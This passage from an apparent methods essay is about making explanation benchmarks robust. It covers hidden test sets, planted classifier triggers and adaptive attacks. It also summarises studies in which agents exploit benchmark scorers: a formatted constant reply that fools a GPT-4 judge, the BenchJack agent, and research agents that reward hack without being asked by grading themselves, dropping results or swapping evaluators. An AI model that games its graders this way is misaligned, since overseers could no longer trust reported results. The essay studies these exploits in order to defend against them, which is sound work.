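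The developers also compared scores on the public and private test sets. The distance between circuit and model (CMD) was nearly the same on both for most methods and tasks, so the circuits seem to work on new inputs. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) was less consistent. On the hard science questions with Llama 3.1, EAP-IG scored 0.98 on the public set and 0.31 on the private one, where random circuits scored 0.25. Two other methods fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. Chance seems unlikely to explain these drops, because each set has 586 questions from the same source and CMD barely changed for these methods. One of the evaluations may contain an error, but outsiders can't check this without the private questions.

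MIB's private sets hide only the inputs. The models, tasks and scoring rule are public, so an entrant can download GPT-2 small and spend weeks searching for the circuit with the best score on the public sentences. If that circuit scores well because of a weakness in the scoring rule, it will probably score well on the private sentences too. Entrants also submit the circuit, not the method that found it, so the organisers can't easily tell a good general method from a long search on one model.

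On the other track, entrants may use any reversible function to turn hidden vectors into features. A very flexible function trained on the score might pass the test by constructing a "carry" variable that the model doesn't use. Testing on new sums would not reveal this if the function had learned a general rule.

The leaderboard also shows scores on the private set, so the set leaks information just as Kaggle's public leaderboard does. A third set that the organisers used only once would give a cleaner final ranking. The Ladder would be of limited use here. Even if its guarantee applied to CMD, which isn't a simple average of right and wrong answers, the possible error with 1,000 sentences would be about 0.1. That is much larger than the differences between the four best methods on the John-and-Mary task for GPT-2 small, which have public scores between 0.02 and 0.03.

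### A competition with four secret triggers

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) hid behaviours instead of inputs in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. They used the 2023 study's ImageNet classifier, which had 12 planted triggers plus four more that the organisers had kept secret. These four were of the ordinary-object type. For example, a spoon in the photograph produces the label "lawn mower".

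In one challenge, entrants made pictures or captions to help people identify the 12 public triggers. The best earlier method had a success rate of 49%, and an entry called RFLA-Gen2 set a new record. The other challenge was to name the four secret triggers by any means. These were the results:

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
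| Prototype Generation | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| FEUD | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| TextCAVs | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Found | Found | Found | Found |

The success is impressive because the triggers were weak, changing the label in only 18% to 40% of test images. It is also better evidence than the results on the public triggers, because entrants could tune their methods to find those.

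Both entries that found everything compared the altered classifier with a normal one, which auditors of a real model may not have. TextCAVs lists the concepts that affect the altered classifier more than the normal one. RFLA-Gen2 trains an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong label, and uses differences between the two classifiers' predictions to help select the best patches.

Four triggers are too few to rank the entries. A tool with a 75% chance of finding each trigger would find all four about 32% of the time, so the difference between three and four could easily be luck. The rules also allowed any method, so the results depend on the teams' skill as well as their tools. The secret triggers were in the same network as the public ones and of the same type as four of them, so entrants could practise on very similar triggers.

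### What to hold out

Hiding one part of a benchmark protects only against methods fitted to that part. There are five main things to consider.

| Held out | What it blocks | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Memorised answers, and lucky scores on public examples | Anything fitted to the model, the behaviour or the score | Low, if organisers can generate new inputs |
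| Models | Circuits and settings found by searching one network | Methods fitted to a family of similar models | Organisers have to run the entrants' code |
| Behaviours | Tools with hints about the known answers | Tools that detect traces of the planting | Training and checking new models |
| Ways of training the models | Tools that detect one kind of trace | Traces that all the training methods share | Several versions of every model |
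| Scoring settings | Explanations tuned to one setting | Weaknesses that all the settings share | Entrants may not know what they should aim for |

New inputs are the easiest to provide and often do the least, as the fixed shapes in XAI-TRIS show.

Hidden models are more useful for testing a method, because entrants have to submit a procedure that works on a network they haven't studied. However, running other people's code can take a lot of computing power. On the larger models, *MIB* left out some methods that needed too much memory or would have taken more than a week. Organisers would therefore need to limit computing time, which could exclude slow but accurate methods.

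Held-out tests work best when they hide both the behaviours and the training methods used to plant them. A tool's success can depend on how designers plant a behaviour, so a new behaviour planted in the usual way is only a partial test.

Scoring settings are harder to hide fairly. If the organisers secretly switch from a black baseline to a grey one, they change which explanation is correct, and an entrant who answered the black-baseline question well could lose points. The organisers could instead publish the question and a range of settings that are all valid for it, then choose from that range at random after submissions close. Secrecy also offers little protection if entrants can reconstruct what is hidden, as Hsia and colleagues did by training copies of EVAL-X's evaluator.

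If a benchmark has five hidden models with 1,000 prompts each, the sample size for testing whether a method works on new models is closer to five than to 5,000. Repeated feedback would very quickly let entrants tune their methods to those five models, so organisers should give entrants only one final score and let them practise on separate public models.

### What secrecy costs

Hidden tests become less useful over time because each published score reveals a little about the data, and some hidden details have to be disclosed when results are published. The competition's four triggers, for example, are now in a table that anyone can read, including developers of new tools. Organisers can replace the test each year, but then scores from different years aren't directly comparable. Running a few older methods on every new test would show how much the difficulty had changed.

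Secrecy also makes results harder to reproduce. If a private score looks wrong, as some of MIB's do, other researchers can't rerun the evaluation to find the reason. They could do so later if the organisers published each test after its last use. The organisers could also publish a cryptographic hash of the test at the start, to show that they hadn't changed it in the meantime. A hash is a short code computed from the files, and almost any change to them would produce a different code.

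Finally, entrants have to trust the organisers. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models without announcing it, and officially listed only 47 as retired. Organisers of explanation benchmarks may also have their own methods in the comparison. EAP-IG and DAS, which won MIB's two tracks, both came from earlier work by members of the MIB team. There is no sign that this influenced the results, and in a small field the same experts often build both methods and benchmarks. But the overlap is a good reason to have someone without a competing method hold the private data and run the final evaluation.

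## Attacking a benchmark before releasing it

Hsia and colleagues published their attacks on ERASER and EVAL-X in 2023, four years after ERASER came out and two years after EVAL-X. Organisers who look for such attacks before release can still change the scoring rule without invalidating anyone's results. Research on adversarial examples shows that this search has to be thorough.

### Thirteen defences that failed

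An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, with a small change that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Early defences against these inputs often failed quickly because their inventors had tested them only against fixed, fairly weak attacks. A better test is an adaptive attack, designed to break a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020.

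They then picked 13 defences from leading conferences and beat every one, although almost all the inventors had run adaptive attacks themselves. Many inventors had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer. This makes the output jump around when the input changes slightly, so an attacker who follows the gradient gets no useful direction. But inputs that fool the classifier may still exist, and an attacker can search for them without using gradients.

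The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried and used only well-known tools. Inventors want their defence to survive, so they may stop looking for weaknesses after a few attacks fail.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Some of their techniques worked on several defences, but no single strategy would have beaten all 13, so they had to study each defence separately.

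Explanation benchmarks also need to be tested against an adaptive attacker, who reads the scoring rule and designs an uninformative explanation to score well under it. Random explanations are a weaker attack because they aren't tailored to the rule.

### A constant reply that beat the best model

AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark for language models, shows how much the two kinds of test can differ. It has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 compares each of a model's answers with one from a reference model. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for answer length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models", which return the same text for every instruction.

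The first replies tried, which praised themselves or asked to be chosen, won less than 1% of the time. If the organisers had used such replies as their null control, the benchmark would have looked safe. But a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's form, so that GPT-4 confused the submission with the question, won 76.8% of the time. An automatic search for text to put in front of that reply raised its win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard.

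Zheng and colleagues tuned the reply on just ten instructions from a public dataset, without using the test instructions. Hiding the test instructions therefore gave no protection, because the weakness was in the judge's prompt template, which is the same for every instruction.

Explanation benchmarks that use a language model to score free-text explanations could have the same weakness. Newer judges may resist this trick, but organisers should still tune a constant explanation against the judge instead of trying only a few obvious ones.

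### Agents that find and repair flaws

Tramèr and colleagues thought that a person had to study each defence. By 2026, language-model agents could do much of this work for benchmarks that run as software. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BenchJack, a coding agent that attacks benchmarks. It reads a benchmark's code, looks for eight classes of flaw, then builds an exploit and runs it through the official procedure. The exploit may use only the information and actions available to an ordinary entrant.

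BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks for AI agents. It got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. The table lists the eight classes of flaw, each with a possible equivalent in explanation benchmarks. BenchJack did not test explanation benchmarks.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Possible equivalent for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Entrant and scorer share an environment | An uploaded method runs in the same process as the scorer |
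| Answers shipped with the test | The entrant can reach the solution | A built model's files reveal its circuit |
| Remote code execution | The scorer runs the entrant's data as code | The scorer runs an uploaded feature function without restrictions |
| Judge prompt injection | Submitted text steers the judge | A free-text explanation contains instructions to the judge |
| Weak string matching | The right keywords are enough | A vague description gets credit for naming the topic |
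| Evaluation logic gaps | Something easier than the task earns full marks | The same two shapes match every answer key |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer relies on signals the entrant can influence | ERASER uses confidence values from the entrant's own model |
| Excessive permissions | The entrant has unnecessary access | Entrants can query the evaluator model without limit |

Another agent then tried to repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, its success rate fell by more than half on only four of them. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, repeating the attack and repair brought the share of hackable tasks below 10% within three rounds, and to zero on two of them.

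Wang and colleagues chose those four because they had held up better after a single repair, so the result doesn't show that repetition can fix a badly designed benchmark. If the agent and the scorer run in the same process, for example, the organisers have to redesign the benchmark to separate them. ERASER has a similar design problem because it lets entrants supply the model, and small changes to the formula are unlikely to solve it.

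### Adding an honest solver

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (June 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at a command line. Three language models tried to pass each task's automatic check without solving the task, and on 323 tasks (16%) at least one succeeded.

These models could not see the code that checks the answers, which probably explains why they hacked only 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack, which reads that code, exploited nearly all of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks it tested. A benchmark can look much safer than it is if the attackers know too little about it.

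To repair the checks, Zhong and colleagues used three agents in a loop:

1. The hacker makes up to three attempts to pass the check without solving the task.
2. The fixer changes the check so that it rejects whatever worked.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it can't pass the new check, the loop discards the change.

They let the hacker read the checking code, which helped it find attacks that others missed. In KernelBench, for example, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and the score is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the submission. One hacker raised the score by slowing down the reference program, which gave a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts by a stronger model without access to the code used this trick.

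A stronger model tested the repaired KernelBench check by attacking it with 15 publicly reported strategies. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time before the repairs and 0% afterwards. The success rate of attacks the model devised itself fell from 76% to 0%. The repairs were less effective on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, where the success rate fell from 39% to 17% for the model's own attacks and from 50% to 39% for attacks suggested by people.

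The KernelBench experiment also shows why the solver matters. To save time, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with one fixed reference solution. That solution didn't use the standard way of submitting custom code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method. The final check stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. After the fixer relaxed two restrictions, the check accepted 98% of honest attempts by one model and 92% by another, and attacks still failed.

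Relaxing a check can also make old attacks work again. When Zhong and colleagues applied the same change to the version from the fifth round, the stronger model's success rate with its own attacks rose from 0% to 61%. Organisers should rerun every earlier attack after each change. Even with a real solver, repairs can cause some honest attempts to fail. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%.

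Simple precautions can prevent many exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on multi-step tasks and found that they exploited flaws in the tasks at rates from 0% to 13.9%. Precautions such as removing access to the grader's private files cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering task success. Models that almost never exploited flaws in the standard tasks did so more often in harder versions, so organisers should test hard cases as well as easy ones.

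### Research agents that exploit their scorers

BenchJack and the hackers were told to cheat, but agents sometimes cheat without being asked. Huang, Xu and colleagues (*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, September 2026) gave 17 language models 38 research tasks, each with a target score. The instructions neither suggested nor prohibited exploiting the scorer. Models exploited it in 2.9% of runs on tasks that asked for a specific program and in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks. On one open-ended task, every model that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself.

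Developing an explanation method is more like the open-ended tasks, because the agent may choose the method, the settings and the results to report. Agents have started to do some of this work. For example, Claude Fable 5 did overnight tuning in *Would this change your answer?*, with no sign of cheating.

Telling agents not to cheat seems to help. In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026), agents rarely exploited the scorer when the instructions explicitly prohibited it.

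Catching cheating afterwards is harder. Li and colleagues collected 169 records of research runs that contained cheating. In 41 the agent had cheated on its own, and in the other 128 the researchers had added cheating to an honest run. Half of the records had at least 264 commands, and typically only one was cheating. Language models had to pick out the cheating commands, and the best one scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which accounts for both missed commands and false alarms.

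Several of the cheats in these records could also occur in research on explanations. Agents left out unfavourable results, trained on held-out labels, or swapped the required evaluation model for a smaller one. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the metrics outside the agent's control and recomputing results independently. For an explanation benchmark, this means the organisers should run the submitted method and compute the score themselves.

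### What transfers to explanation benchmarks

Organisers could adopt the attacking part of these loops fairly directly, by having an agent read the scoring code, propose uninformative explanations and tune them to raise their scores. There seems to be no published example of this. Many of the exploits in agent benchmarks relied on software faults, whereas the wrapper and encoding attacks exploit a gap between what the score measures and what it should measure. It is unclear how well current agents would find such gaps.

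Replacing the honest solver is harder. Anyone can check whether a KernelBench program is fast and gives the right output, but nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary language model. Organisers therefore can't tell whether a repair has started to reject faithful explanations unless they test it on constructed cases, such as networks trained to follow a known circuit or simple classifiers that apply a hand-written rule.

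Li and colleagues use a similar safeguard in AutoBenchmark, a system in which an agent builds benchmarks for other agents. The agent must supply a reference solution, and the system accepts the benchmark only if this solution scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Otherwise, an agent aiming for difficult tasks could make them impossible. Similarly, an explanation benchmark is faulty if a correct explanation scores badly on it, however difficult the benchmark seems.

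One correct explanation isn't enough, as the reference solution for KernelBench showed. Suppose a classifier's confidence that a review is positive is 0.9 if the review contains "like" or "great", and 0.1 otherwise. It is given the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." Deleting both words lowers the confidence to 0.1, so an explanation that highlights both has a comprehensiveness of 0.8. Deleting only one doesn't change the confidence. If the benchmark lets explanations highlight only one word, no explanation can score above zero.

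Organisers who tested only a classifier that looks for "great" would miss this problem. Their constructed cases should also include features that can substitute for each other, features that matter only in combination, and features that cancel noise.

### A protocol for testing before release

Organisers could use the following protocol.

1. Write down what the score should measure, what entrants will control, and what would count as a failure.
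2. Submit several correct explanations on the constructed cases. If any of them scores badly, repair the benchmark before going further.
3. Submit four kinds of attack. These are random explanations, random explanations with a wrapped model (if entrants may supply the model), explanations that encode the predicted label, and explanations optimised directly for the score.
4. Record the cheating baseline, along with the attackers' access, computing budget and number of attempts.
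5. Repair the benchmark, then rerun every earlier attack and every correct explanation.
6. Bring in new attackers who had no part in the repairs, and repeat until they can't push the cheating baseline above the limit set in step 1.

Attackers should have at least as much access as a determined entrant will, and preferably more. Organisers should also hide a few attacks and correct explanations from the people repairing the benchmark, and use them for a final check.

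If $U$ is the set of uninformative submissions that the attackers have tried, and $S(u)$ is the score of submission $u$, the estimated cheating baseline is

$$\hat{B} = \max_{u \in U} S(u)$$

Directly optimised explanations don't automatically belong in $U$, because the search queries the model and may therefore find real information about it. Organisers can avoid this problem by using a constructed case and limiting the search to explanations that leave out every feature the classifier uses. In the two-word example, the search could highlight "movie" or "acting" but not "like" or "great", so any points it earned would be undeserved.

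This search would score zero on such a simple classifier, but it might do much better on a neural network, as Zhang and McMillan's test with an all-black image suggests.

### Applying the protocol to film reviews

Hsia and colleagues' results on the Movies dataset include the numbers needed to test ERASER's two scores. LIME had the best "honest" result, meaning the best without the wrapper, in every row. The cheating baseline uses random words with the wrapper.

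| Score | Random words | Best honest method | Cheating baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Sufficiency | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Sum of the two | −0.05 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

LIME scores 0.37 higher than random words on comprehensiveness, but 0.27 lower than the cheating baseline. If entrants may supply the model, one who highlights random words could therefore top a leaderboard of honest methods, so comprehensiveness fails. Sufficiency and the sum fail too. Comprehensiveness also fails on MultiRC, so the verdict doesn't depend on the Movies figures, which may contain a copying error.

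The ranking would change if everyone used the wrapper. Attention weights had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three honest methods without the wrapper and have the highest with it. Wrapped LIME still beats wrapped random words, but random words probably score lower partly because the case detector was right less often for them, at 85.0% compared with 91.2% to 93.7% for the other methods. With a perfect detector, every explanation would get the same score.

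The organisers can rule out the wrapper by supplying the model themselves. Random words then score 0.01 again, but this is only a minimum baseline. New attackers would still have to try label-encoding and directly optimised explanations on the supplied model. Hsia and colleagues tested label-encoding explanations only on EVAL-X, so their results don't provide a cheating baseline for this version of the benchmark.

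EVAL-X also fails, because at 100 tokens the word-count attack almost matches the classifier's accuracy on full reviews, so a genuine explanation could hardly score higher.

EVAL-X has a second score, AUROC, which is the chance that the evaluator rates a random positive review as more positive than a random negative one. At 10 tokens, the attack with home-made copies showed up in accuracy, but AUROC fell only from 92.0% to 91.6%. Organisers should therefore record a separate cheating baseline for every score they publish.

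### What a pass cannot prove

The estimate $\hat{B}$ can only be too low, because a better attacker might find a higher-scoring submission. On KernelBench, for example, all 133 attacks based on published strategies failed after the repairs. If these were independent samples of all possible attacks, the true success rate would probably be below about 2%. But they came from only 15 strategies, and with 15 independent samples the upper limit would be about 18%. Even that limit assumes future attackers will use similar strategies, but an adaptive attacker will deliberately look for a different one.

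Attackers built on the same language model may miss the same flaws. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their loop repairs only the flaws its hacker agent finds, and that people had suggested attacks the agents missed. Organisers should use several models and at least a few human experts.

A low cheating baseline shows only that the known uninformative submissions score badly, and the benchmark might still rank honest methods in the wrong order. Comparing the methods separately on constructed cases can test the ranking, but the result may not hold for ordinary models.

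Some flaws can't be fixed by changing the scoring rule. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the checker can't detect whether the agent did so, because ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result. Explanation benchmarks have this problem when two networks produce identical outputs by different mechanisms. A score based only on outputs can't show which mechanism an explanation should describe, so organisers would have to examine the network's internal activations or make a narrower claim about what the score measures.
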